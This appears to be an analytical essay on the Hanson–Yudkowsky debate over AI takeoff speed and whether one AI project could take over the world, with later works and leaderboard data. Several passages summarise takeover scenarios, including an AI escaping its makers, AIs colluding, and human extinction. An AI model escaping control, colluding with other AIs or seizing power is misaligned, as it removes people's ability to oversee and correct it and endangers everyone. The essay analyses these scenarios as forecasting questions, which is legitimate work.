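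In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", named after business plans whose sales charts run flat and then shoot upwards, Hanson imagined a firm that studies many models of demand and finds that some predict slow growth and others explosive growth. Since explosive growth would turn a million dollars into billions, the firm calls itself a great investment even if the chance of success is 0.1%. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no general law rules out such growth, and that he expected the vast majority of AIs to go nowhere too. Hanson replied that he didn't rule out explosive growth, but that being able to find a model that allows it is very weak evidence that it will happen.

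### Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's ranking

Hanson also tried to check Yudkowsky's theory against history. In June, Yudkowsky had written that a few rare innovations, such as sex or science, change the process that does the improving, and that "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson turned this into a ranking of innovations by how much they should raise growth:

1. a new main process for finding designs, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or full AI;
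2. an improvement to how such a process works, such as cells, sex, writing or science;
3. an ordinary innovation that makes further innovations easier.

Hanson compared the ranking with the main events in the fossil record. These were the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like microbes (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1) and animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five belonged to the middle rank and none to the top. Human culture, which should have been among the biggest events according to the ranking, was far less noticeable than these five. Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor and said only that it did not strongly support the ranking.

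Hanson considered the last three transitions a better guide. If the ranking were right, the arrival of humans should have raised growth much more than farming or industry did, but he thought all three jumps were of similar size. By his round figures, the arrival of humans sped up growth by a factor of about 136, between the factors for industry and farming, although this compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human economy.

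The proposed causes fitted no better. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson thought farming began when people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. He concluded that an AI able to change its own workings might still lack the wisdom to change them usefully.

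Yudkowsky answered in full on 21 November, in "Observing Optimization". He argued that growth totals do not measure the speed of optimization. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves. Better weapons may likewise reduce the human population. Yudkowsky would have preferred to measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change, but fossils rarely reveal this. He added that biologists had given up simple measures of evolutionary progress in the 1960s, when George Williams pointed out that the "lowly" liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog.

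In a second post that day, Yudkowsky went through Hanson's list of innovations from the fossil record. He said the speed of optimization depends on how many good designs lie close to the present one, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the search uses them. He thought cells mostly opened up new designs, and he called it "a matter of taste" whether they also changed the process of evolution. He thought sex clearly did change it. He wrote "Meh, so what" about the thread-like microbes. He denied ever holding that an innovation's effect depends only on whether it changes the process, and Hanson agreed that many other things matter.

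Yudkowsky was right about the wolves, and his answer invalidates the test as Hanson ran it. But it also leaves Yudkowsky's theory with little support from history, because with three adjustable quantities and a loose rule about what counts as a change in the process, he could have explained almost any fossil record. Hanson had already raised this difficulty in June, when he asked why a future change in the process should be expected to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups were not connected to such changes.

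Parts of the theory can be tested. Yudkowsky guessed that evolution speeds up with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit, so that going from a thousand animals to a million would help as much as going from a million to a billion. He noted that a laboratory experiment could check this. On 3 December he also listed outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was right. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In another, programmers push an AI smoothly past human level and no intelligence explosion follows. He deserves credit for making such risky predictions, but nobody could check them until such AIs existed.

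### Tested concepts in untested conditions

In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that people should test a theory on cases close at hand before applying it to the distant future, because he thought it "way too easy" to make up new theories. He gave the example of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. When companies asked him whether these markets could forecast distant events, he said yes, but that anyone who doubted it should test them on many similar questions with answers due soon. Likewise, a physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids in the distant universe should look for some nearby.

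Yudkowsky asked how someone following this rule would have predicted the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that could have been tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. The concession is considerable because the arrival of humans is one of the events he was generalising from. But an untested theory would not necessarily have produced a better forecast. Yudkowsky doubted that he would have foreseen birds and humans if he had watched the first replicator appear.

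In his longer reply, "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that a concept can fit all the data and still be a poor guide, because other concepts fit equally well. His example was a model from growth economics in which people make new ideas by combining old ones three at a time, so a hundred ideas allow 161,700 combinations. The model implies that there are always more ideas than people to explore them. But any other formula that gives a surplus of ideas would fit the same history, so the history doesn't confirm that new ideas come from combining old ones.

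Moore's Law is also hard to extrapolate to self-improving AI, because several accounts of it fit the past. Yudkowsky suggested that computing power might grow with time, with the money spent on research and factories, or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. The predictions from these accounts differ only once researchers run on the chips they design. Even a forecaster who picks the right trend can misapply it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2008. Supercomputers became even more powerful than he expected, but human-level AI had not arrived by then.

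Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's Law would have gone as it did if the computers of 1970 could already have run a human-level researcher at normal speed. He also asked which tested concept gave the answer. Hanson pointed to his own 1998 paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which he called early and crude. Yudkowsky read it and complained that its machine workers became cheaper but never faster than people. Hanson said that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their speed, hours and training. Yudkowsky replied that adding people is not the same as adding time, because ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Hanson allowed that a model could treat speed separately.

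The weak point in Hanson's rule was that nobody had tested his concepts on an economy of machine researchers. They had passed many tests on human economies, but his model of a machine economy was about as new as Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that growth specialists could judge this better than the blog's readers, and he suggested his colleague Garrett Jones as a referee. Yudkowsky was interested but said he wouldn't necessarily trust a specialist whose professional experience was entirely with humans.

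Years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo revived part of Hanson's complaint in *3rd discussion*, a summary of an exchange with Yudkowsky. Ngo argued that the case against Hanson had relied on one very powerful abstraction and had taken too little account of how messy such abstractions become in the real world. The abstraction was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at finding the next ones. In his view, this had led Yudkowsky to predict a dramatic jump, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare. Yudkowsky replied that "the world is messy" is of little use unless one can tell which way the mess will shift the outcome. Ngo thought one could, because mess makes the abstraction apply less well. He is probably right in general, though the same point applies to Hanson's growth modes.

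### The burden of proof

Hanson and Yudkowsky each placed the burden of proof on the other. On 18 November Hanson wrote that it was "up to" Yudkowsky to show why anyone should expect a single, suddenly superpowerful AI, since the concepts behind that forecast were new and few other analysts used them. On 3 December Yudkowsky observed that the AI programs of the day did not share what they had learned, and said that if Hanson expected this to change, "it'd be up to you to make that case". Yudkowsky was now extending a present trend himself, which his own rule permits only if the way people build AI stays much the same until the takeoff.

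He also argued that a very fast takeoff needs less proof than it seems to. He called this an "antiprediction", a claim that sounds startling only because people give too much weight to a small range of possibilities. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. The gap between a week and a century is narrow on a scale that runs in powers of ten from the Planck time, the tiny natural unit of time in physics, to the age of the universe. He concluded that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

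That gap is four powers of ten out of about 61, or less than 7% of the scale. But about 34 of the 61 cover times too short for the processor to perform one operation, so more than half the scale is irrelevant. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "pretty naive", and two days later he said that his case would still hold if takeoff took two years. The argument has the same weakness he found in Hanson's, because its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of scale.

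Yudkowsky was open to the outside view in principle. He wrote that if he had seen what happened on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead. Without such data, Hanson could reasonably ask for more evidence for the more specific story. But Hanson also needed evidence for his own estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover, since he gave a chance of a quarter to a half that his series of growth modes would not continue. A sudden takeover would presumably be one way for the series to break. For its probability to stay below 1%, fewer than one in 25 breaks could be takeovers if the chance of a break is a quarter, or fewer than one in 50 if it is a half. The growth record can't justify odds that low, so Hanson needed separate reasons to think that no single project could keep its gains to itself.

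## How each way of telling the story shapes its ending

Hanson could not get those reasons from the growth record, because it covers how much people produced in each era but not who ended up with it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, follows one thing at a time in his history, and everybody who might copy that thing, sell to it or stop it is absent until he adds them. Each man started from a way of telling the story that made his own ending look natural and the other's look odd.

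### Two histories of life on Earth

In his first reply to Yudkowsky, in June 2008, Hanson wrote that he had told his "story of everything" in terms of "realized capability", meaning population and resource use. He had stayed largely agnostic about which innovations were behind the big changes. This economic framing presents the future as change in totals and growth rates produced by many interacting parties.

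Yudkowsky's post of 19 November, "The First World Takeover", is his best example of the agentic framing, which presents the future as the acts and growing power of one system. It opens with the Big Bang. For nine billion years not much happened, because a star that burned longer or brighter than its neighbours could not pass that quality on. Then a molecule on Earth began to copy itself. Yudkowsky supposed that the chance of such a molecule forming by accident was 10⁻³⁰. If it then made ten billion copies, an observer's chance of coming across the pattern would rise to 10⁻²⁰. He thought it mattered more that some copies contained errors, and that some of these altered copies were better at copying themselves. This began a search for good designs, the only one in the universe at the time.

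Yudkowsky added a thought experiment that shows how the two framings differ. Somebody deletes the first few tons of primitive replicators and puts in a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life falls almost to nothing, so a historian who measured population and resources would have to record a catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought that history would instead leap forward by billions of years, and that the lost mass would return in "a handful of easy doublings". If each cell weighed as much as a bacterium, it would take about fifty doublings, but that is still only weeks at one doubling a day.

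Hanson could not imagine that Yudkowsky expected him to disagree with any of this. Yudkowsky said he had expected a disagreement about interpretation or emphasis. Although Hanson joked that after twenty-one years of marriage he knew better than to pick fights about emphasis, that was mostly what they disagreed about here.

The post's title also overstates the history. Partway through, Yudkowsky remarked that evolution took over the world, not the first replicator, since few copies of that molecule are still around. He keeps the word "takeover", but what takes over changes from a molecule to a process, and then to everything alive. The replicator's descendants have competed with one another ever since. A world full of one program's rival descendants would be very different from a world that one program controls, and Hanson could have used the origin of life as an example of the first.

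### What each framing measures

| | Economic framing | Agentic framing |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Many parties who trade and compete | One system that searches for better designs |
| Quantity tracked | Population, resources and output | How rare and how good the designs are that the system can find |
| Clock | The time in which output doubles | The number of steps of thought |
| Held constant | What goes on inside each worker or machine | What everybody outside the system does |
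| The end | A new, faster rate of growth | One system decides what happens next |
| Cannot appear unless somebody adds it | One party with nearly all the gains | Suppliers, imitators, rivals and governments |

Each man noticed early what the other left out. In June, Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky's theory had so far implied nothing about "transition inequality", or how far the people who start a new era end up ahead of everybody else. In December, Yudkowsky tried to explain what bothered him about Hanson's analyses. He saw them as full of humanlike "little black boxes" that became cheaper and more numerous but never faster or smarter. He wanted to open a box and ask what would happen if somebody enlarged the brain inside or rewrote its software. Then, "to be symmetrical", he admitted that he spent little time thinking about more than one box at a time, and that when he imagined having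 more hardware, he imagined having to build one bigger brain.

Hanson replied the next day, in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", that a model isn't flawed just because it leaves things out. Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless. Economists treat people as identical, selfish, immortal and perfectly informed until they have a reason to be more realistic. Critics usually complain that such models contain too little humanity, so he found it odd to hear that they contained too much. He wrote that an economist usually can't tell whether the agents in a model are people or AIs. He suggested that more realistic models of AIs could let them copy themselves, keep backups, run at various speeds, and buy and sell parts of minds.

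Yudkowsky replied that this still left out bigger brains and better software. Hanson said these were improvements to the parts on sale, and that he and Yudkowsky had been arguing all along about how easy such improvements would be. Hanson was right that an economist can put smarter minds into a model, but his model treats the improvements as goods that anybody can buy. It therefore excludes an AI that finds a better way to think and keeps it to itself, without any argument that such an AI can't exist.

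The choice of quantity also affects how much growth a takeover seems to require. On 10 December Hanson, measuring capability by "something like economic product", guessed that Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow by more than twenty powers of ten in about a week, or some sixty doublings. He reasoned that the world holds nearly ten billion people, so a machine able to take it over must be about ten powers of ten bigger than one person, and it would start out far smaller than a person. Yudkowsky thought that figure was wrong. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, the threshold above which it would improve itself rapidly. Two to six powers of ten of improvement would then take it to nanotechnology, with further growth after that.

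Much of this gap comes from how capability is measured. If capability is like economic output, an AI has to outproduce the rest of the world to beat it, but if capability is skill at finding designs, the AI may need only one decisive design. Yudkowsky compared this to a human's gun against a lion's paws. Output is probably too demanding a measure, since small armies have beaten societies with large economies. But a hunter depends on other people to make and sell the gun, powder and shot, and Yudkowsky's comparison leaves them out.

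### One laboratory, told both ways

A hypothetical case shows where each framing is incomplete. Ten laboratories each do one unit of AI research, and then one builds an AI that doubles its own research speed.

In the story an economist might tell, the field's output rises from ten units to eleven, and world output hardly moves. The laboratory sells its new tool to pay for the computers, and some of its staff leave for better offers. Within six months, the other nine laboratories have something as good. The field now produces twenty units, the inventors are rich, and another laboratory probably makes the next improvement.

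The same event goes differently when the story follows the AI and leaves out the other nine laboratories. The next doubling would take a year of research at the old speed, but the AI works twice as fast and finishes it in six months. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total never reaches twelve months, however many follow. Within the year, the laboratory has an AI far beyond anything its makers understand.

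The economic version holds only if improvements reach rivals before the leader uses them to widen its lead. The agentic version holds only if each doubling takes no more work than the last and nobody copies the AI, overtakes it or shuts it down within the year.

Neither ending follows from the opening event, and a reader who keeps track of both the AI and its rivals can see why. Suppose the rivals copy everything after a delay of six months and discover nothing for themselves, while the leader improves as in the agentic version:

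| Months since the first doubling | Leader's speed | Each rival's speed | Leader's share of all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 18% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 31% |
| 10½ | 16 | 2 | 47% |
| 11¼ | 32 | 2 | 64% |

Suppose instead that each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before. The leader then doubles its speed once a year. With the same six-month delay, its share rises to 18% after each doubling and falls back to 10% when the rivals catch up, and this cycle repeats for as long as the doublings continue. The leak is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how fast the leader improves relative to it.

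The total also doesn't show how output is divided across the field. In the last row of the table, the field produces 50 units, 32 from the leader and 18 from everyone else. Ten equal laboratories producing five units each would have the same total, and their growth curve could look the same.

In the real debate, each man sometimes made the other supply a missing premise. When Yudkowsky allowed for a takeoff lasting two years, Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he was still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". He was probably right about that, but his forecast now included secrecy, or at least good protection.

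Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary firm that improves its own tools in private, recast Yudkowsky's scenario as a business plan, and people who read business plans ask about competitors and costs. Yudkowsky noticed the change and said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and returns on investment, because people who believed in such a tool would not act like that.

### Charges of bias

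Hanson also suggested that people liked Yudkowsky's kind of story for bad reasons. At the Jane Street debate in 2011, he compared it to a James Bond film in which a villain on an island has a secret device and a staff in matching jumpsuits, and to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with a few companions. Hanson said such a villain is fun to fight, but nobody innovates on that scale alone. In 2008 he had called the scenario "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", since it would make people with deep insights far more valuable than they had ever been.

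Hanson drew the contrast most sharply on 9 December, in "Two Visions Of Heritage". He described his own view as a "dry account" in which impersonal competition shapes small individuals. He described Yudkowsky's as a "grand inspiring saga" in which a team of geniuses makes a God, and everything depends on whether they taught it to love the right things. Yudkowsky said the description did not represent his views "even poorly".

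A flattering forecast may still be true, so these remarks are weak arguments. They also apply to both sides, since economists have their own reasons to like a future that they can model. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson's dislike of "a God to rule us all" was adding emotional force to the disagreement, and he accepted that people could equally suspect him of not wanting to believe in Hanson's future.

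In "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky denied that his drama was the one Hanson described. He wrote that a final battle between good and evil would be easy by comparison, because it takes only a desperate effort. In his own story, people were handling forces so extreme that every idea they had was wrong, and they had to defeat themselves. This answers the charge of crude morality but does little to answer the charge of drama, since his version is also a gripping plot.

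Hanson also tried to support the charge with psychology. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", posted on 26 November, he drew on a Science article in which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope argued that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones. Hanson inferred that people are primed to expect a global conflict with a uniform, alien enemy, to make overconfident plans against it, and to neglect the prospect of trillions of quirky creatures who mostly get along. He conceded that a picture can be true even if people are biased towards it.

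The passages he quoted support this only weakly, because they give the direction of each effect but not its size, and they concern everyday matters such as studying, attending a lecture or choosing a bet. The same findings also count against Hanson. By his own summary, people who think about the distant future rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions, and neglect detail and variation. This describes a forecast from three growth modes at least as well as it describes anything Yudkowsky wrote.

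Yudkowsky objected to the inference as well. He argued that even if people are biased towards a future with nine particular features, the real future need not have the opposite of all nine. If each feature had an even chance and all were independent, the favoured picture and its exact opposite would each have a probability of 1 in 512, and the other 510 combinations would be mixtures. Yudkowsky concluded that Hanson should recommend paying attention to any future with at least one neglected feature, which covers far more possibilities than the exact opposite. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding matching details however many a story already has, though he admitted that the article had no data directly testing this.

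There is firmer evidence that detail makes stories more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The longer story includes the shorter one, so it can't be more probable. Yet participants gave higher estimates when the story supplied a plausible cause for the suspension, with a geometric mean of 0.47% against 0.14%. The estimates are tiny and concern ordinary diplomacy a year ahead, so the threefold difference can't be assumed to hold for forecasts about AI.

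This is a problem for anyone who forecasts by telling a story, including Hanson. His account of the race to build emulations is an economic story made up of a sequence of events, and each added event makes the whole less probable. In his post on "hockey-stick" sales forecasts, he warned that new ventures rarely lack "coherent stories", and that warning also applies to his emulation scenario.

Yudkowsky thought that imagining any specific future could distort judgement, and on 9 December he described his defences in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." One was to imagine several ways the future could go. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers rarely end a trial by offering the jury three alternative motives. A list of alternatives is more likely to contain the truth than a single detailed story, even though it sounds weaker.

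He also asked whether he could squeeze an argument onto a T-shirt. If it still made sense there, it didn't depend on every detail being right. He gave three examples:

- Computing power doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains and yet far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains.
- Humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much power.

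Yudkowsky thought that any one of these routes alone could lead to a rapid takeoff. If so, his case is stronger than it looks. If three independent routes each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 49%, compared with 0.8% for a story that needed all three.

But all three slogans are about how fast and how far an AI might improve, not about its rivals. For one AI to leave all the others behind, every route also requires that the leader keeps its gains, and adding more routes doesn't make that premise more likely. If the premise had a 10% chance of being true, the 49% would shrink to about 5%. Yudkowsky's defence answers the charge of too much detail for his claims about speed and size, but not for his claim about locality.

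On the same day, in "The Bad Guy Bias", Hanson quoted a newspaper column about how people react more strongly to tragedies that somebody caused than to those that nobody intended. He expected the same bias to make people worry too much about evil alien intent and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed. People kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI, he said, instead of trying to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default. The criticism applies to films about killer robots but not to Yudkowsky's scenario, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

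### Arguments that work in either framing

The choice of genre does not explain the whole debate, because the two men also argued about causes that fit either framing. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list of factors that decide how far a winning firm gets ahead, and Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to it. On 7 December Hanson wrote that the real sticking point was locality. He traced it to the question of how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture, meaning a few basic design choices, and how much from its content, meaning the many small, separate pieces of knowledge and skill it holds.

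At Jane Street, Hanson compared intelligence to the "betterness" of New York, which consists of thousands of little things and can't be found in any one place. Yudkowsky said that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a function, because one can ask what makes a car go forward and expect an answer. Hanson's comparison suits a story about many parties, and Yudkowsky's suits a story about one. But the comparisons are also rival claims about minds, and experiments on real AI systems can provide evidence about them.

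The framing does not always determine the ending. Yudkowsky told Hanson in December that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group would not race ahead of humans. If AIs outpaced humans but not one another, many agents could make agreements without any single one winning, and it could still end very badly for people. Hanson's dry account ends in explosive growth, so an economic framing does not require a prediction of slow change.

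The framings had a limited effect. They influenced which actors each man considered from the start, and so which premises he defended early and which he defended only when asked. Yudkowsky's main statement of his position hardly discussed locality, the point Hanson most wanted him to argue for. Hanson said plenty about who gains from growth, but he had to draw on arguments outside his growth curves, and he gave much less thought to what a single machine might do with a thousand times the brainpower.

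### Three works of 2025

Both framings are still in use, and three widely read works from 2025 show what has changed.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month. Its plot is agentic, with an AI that speeds up the research behind its own successors. But it also estimates how much AI speeds up the company's progress in algorithms, from 1.5 times in early 2026 to about 50 times in September 2027, and how much of the world's AI computing power each side has. Rivals and governments are in the story from early on. Chinese spies steal one of the models, and American officials have to decide whether to slow down. In the darker of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other, and people do not survive.

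This deals with much of Hanson's complaint about missing characters, but the dates, spies and committees add many details that could be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that readers will find the story more believable because of those details. The second ending helps by reminding readers that the first is not fixed.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is closer to the old form. Its middle section tells the story of a single AI, called Sable, that escapes from the company that made it and eventually brings about human extinction. They present the route as invented and the ending as the prediction, and compare this to a game against a chess program, where a beginner can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is the T-shirt test again, and it is a reasonable way to use fiction. But the premises have changed. As the "anyone"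 in the title indicates, the argument doesn't depend on which laboratory gets there first, or by how much. Rejecting the story's lone AI therefore doesn't answer the book's main argument, which concerns what any AI much smarter than people would want and be able to do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, use the same economic framing as Hanson but disagree with him greatly about speed. They focus on how a technology spreads through society, and they distinguish inventing new methods, building useful products, and the slow process of adopting them. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well.

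In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI is something that people and organisations adopt. Like Hanson's totals, the account doesn't include an AI that acts for itself unless someone adds it. Narayanan and Kapoor address that possibility by arguing that people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what those systems have the power to do, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. This argument supports far more of their conclusion than the comparison with electric motors, since factory owners never had to stop motors from acting on their own.

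## Could one project pull away from the rest?

A project that improves its AI quickly will pull away from its rivals only if they can't make the same improvements soon afterwards. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to leave a single party with the option of becoming the world's highest decision-maker. He described this as a fact about the technology, whether or not the party ever used the option. Hanson had said the day before that anyone who thought AI was far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument".

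### Architecture and content

Hanson thought the answer depended on how much of an AI's ability comes from its basic architecture and how much from its many small pieces of content. Developers can move a piece of content from one system to another without rebuilding the rest, so they can copy it, sell it and add it to a shared stock. In "Wrapping Up", Hanson imagined a large community of developers with paying customers, similar designs and shared content. If their AIs improved mostly by accumulating content, at a rate that depended mostly on the content they already had, he thought the whole industry might grow very fast, but he found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

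If AI depended on a few deep insights, a small team might find them, tell nobody and pull ahead. Yudkowsky expected such insights because of the history of science. He wrote that alchemists memorised endless things they could do with acid, but the work became much easier once scientists understood chemistry. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can only master them by learning the details. In 2010 he was already comparing minds with cities, writing that making a city work is "mostly getting lots of details right".

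Yudkowsky wanted to separate whether compact insights exist from whether a group of a given size would find them in a reasonable time. He was right to, but the distinction makes his own case harder, because for one project to win, the insights must exist and the same people must find a long run of them before anybody else does. He wrote on 8 December that he had tried the day before to work out how much of AI came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty". In the rest of that post, he argues that human brains leave enormous room for improvement. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a few insights would be enough to achieve that improvement.

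Hanson imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its effectiveness, just enough to let it find the next. Together they multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought this was "nowhere near enough" for a takeover, which he thought required more than twenty powers of ten. That would take more than sixty such insights.

But a million is six powers of ten, the most Yudkowsky thought an AI would need to get from its critical point to nanotechnology. The calculation is evidence against a takeover only if the AI has to outproduce the world.

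The calculation also assumes that no insights leak to rivals. If rivals learn ten of the twenty, the leader ends up about a thousand times ahead of them, not a million. If each insight independently has a 90% chance of staying secret for long enough, there is only about a 12% chance that all twenty will. In Hanson's 2016 restatement of the scenario, which Muehlhauser reprints, one team must find a powerful set of innovations first and also keep the others from learning them.

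Insights may be harder to protect than content. An employee who changes jobs can quickly explain one important idea, but can't easily carry away thousands of small improvements to a laboratory's code.

### Cyc

Hanson's main example of an AI project built on content was Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge that Douglas Lenat's team wrote out by hand as logical statements. Lenat had earlier built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet". Lenat wanted programmers to enter knowledge until the system had enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

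In "I Heart Cyc" (1 December 2008), Hanson called this a reasonable view. He admitted that people disputed many of Cyc's design choices, and that it held too little of our common sense to justify expecting human-level AI soon. But he said no other collection came near it in size and scope, and that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would translate Cyc's knowledge into their own formats. He added that if architecture is overrated, an explosion that starts from better architecture is less plausible.

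Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still understand the number four, but nothing about the real world. Cyc also lacked probabilistic reasoning, senses and any way to act. He said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon.

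Hanson objected that people would fail the test too, since nobody could hold a conversation if every word they heard were replaced with a random one. Yudkowsky answered that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He added that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson said that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones.

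Yudkowsky made the stronger case in this exchange, since today's leading models aren't built on Cyc. But Cyc's failure doesn't settle the argument about content, because an AI may need to know an enormous amount even if entering it by hand is a bad way to teach it.

### Whether different AIs can share what they learn

Yudkowsky gave his main argument for locality on 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He first argued that a capable AI would be a generalist. A human skill such as biological research depends on many specialised parts of the brain, which pass information to one another like production lines in an economy. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike skill at biological research and nothing else, just as one wouldn't expect an economy to be able to make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

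He then argued that such AIs would struggle to trade what they learned. Suppose two AIs with identical code see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are effectively in different languages. They could look at the same apple to identify a shared concept, and slowly build a common vocabulary. AIs with different designs would find this far harder. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. It was easier to give the program examples and let it learn, and cheaper computing would make that easier still.

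Yudkowsky expected the same barrier for improvements to code, because an AI can change its own code more easily than it can adapt the change for a differently built AI. He allowed that AIs from one family might share improvements if their makers designed them to, and that a very general algorithm might be worth selling. But an AI that could understand and install such an algorithm would already be able to do AI theory, and he thought the takeoff would have started by then.

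Hanson answered on 6 December, in "Shared AI Wins", that almost every technology begins with a wide variety of designs and then converges. People once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once they learned what worked, the popular designs became standard because so many others already used them. He argued that AI researchers built incompatible systems because they wanted to write papers, whereas makers of commercial software try much harder to match standards. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture.

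Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby was an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson replied that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents then direct their attention and tell them things. He argued that any AI project would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

Today's language models do inherit it, because their makers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Yudkowsky was largely right about the method, since developers still mostly train a new model on examples instead of transplanting concepts from an old one. But this hasn't kept the gains within one project, because a model's written answers are themselves examples, and a rival can train on them without knowing anything about the concepts inside the model. Ordinary language serves as the common language that Yudkowsky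 thought AIs would have to construct.

Designs have also converged, as Hanson expected. Nearly all the leading language models are variants of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A developer can give away a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so that others get both its architecture and its content.

### How long leads have lasted

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had led the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to the Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median model stayed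 on top for about seven weeks.

The count is of models, so it includes cases in which a firm overtook its own earlier model. It also depends on very small differences. Epoch AI gave these scores to four models released between February and April 2026: 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 156.1 for OpenAI's standard GPT-5.4 and 155.1 for Meta's Muse Spark. Each score has a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the 1.5-point spread among these four firms equals about five weeks of progress.

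A harder test of whether gains spread is how long it takes until anyone can download a model as good as the best one. The leading American firms mostly keep their weights private and sell access, while the makers of "open-weight" models publish theirs. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The delay averaged four months. This criterion is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings. If it must have the higher score, the delay is six months.

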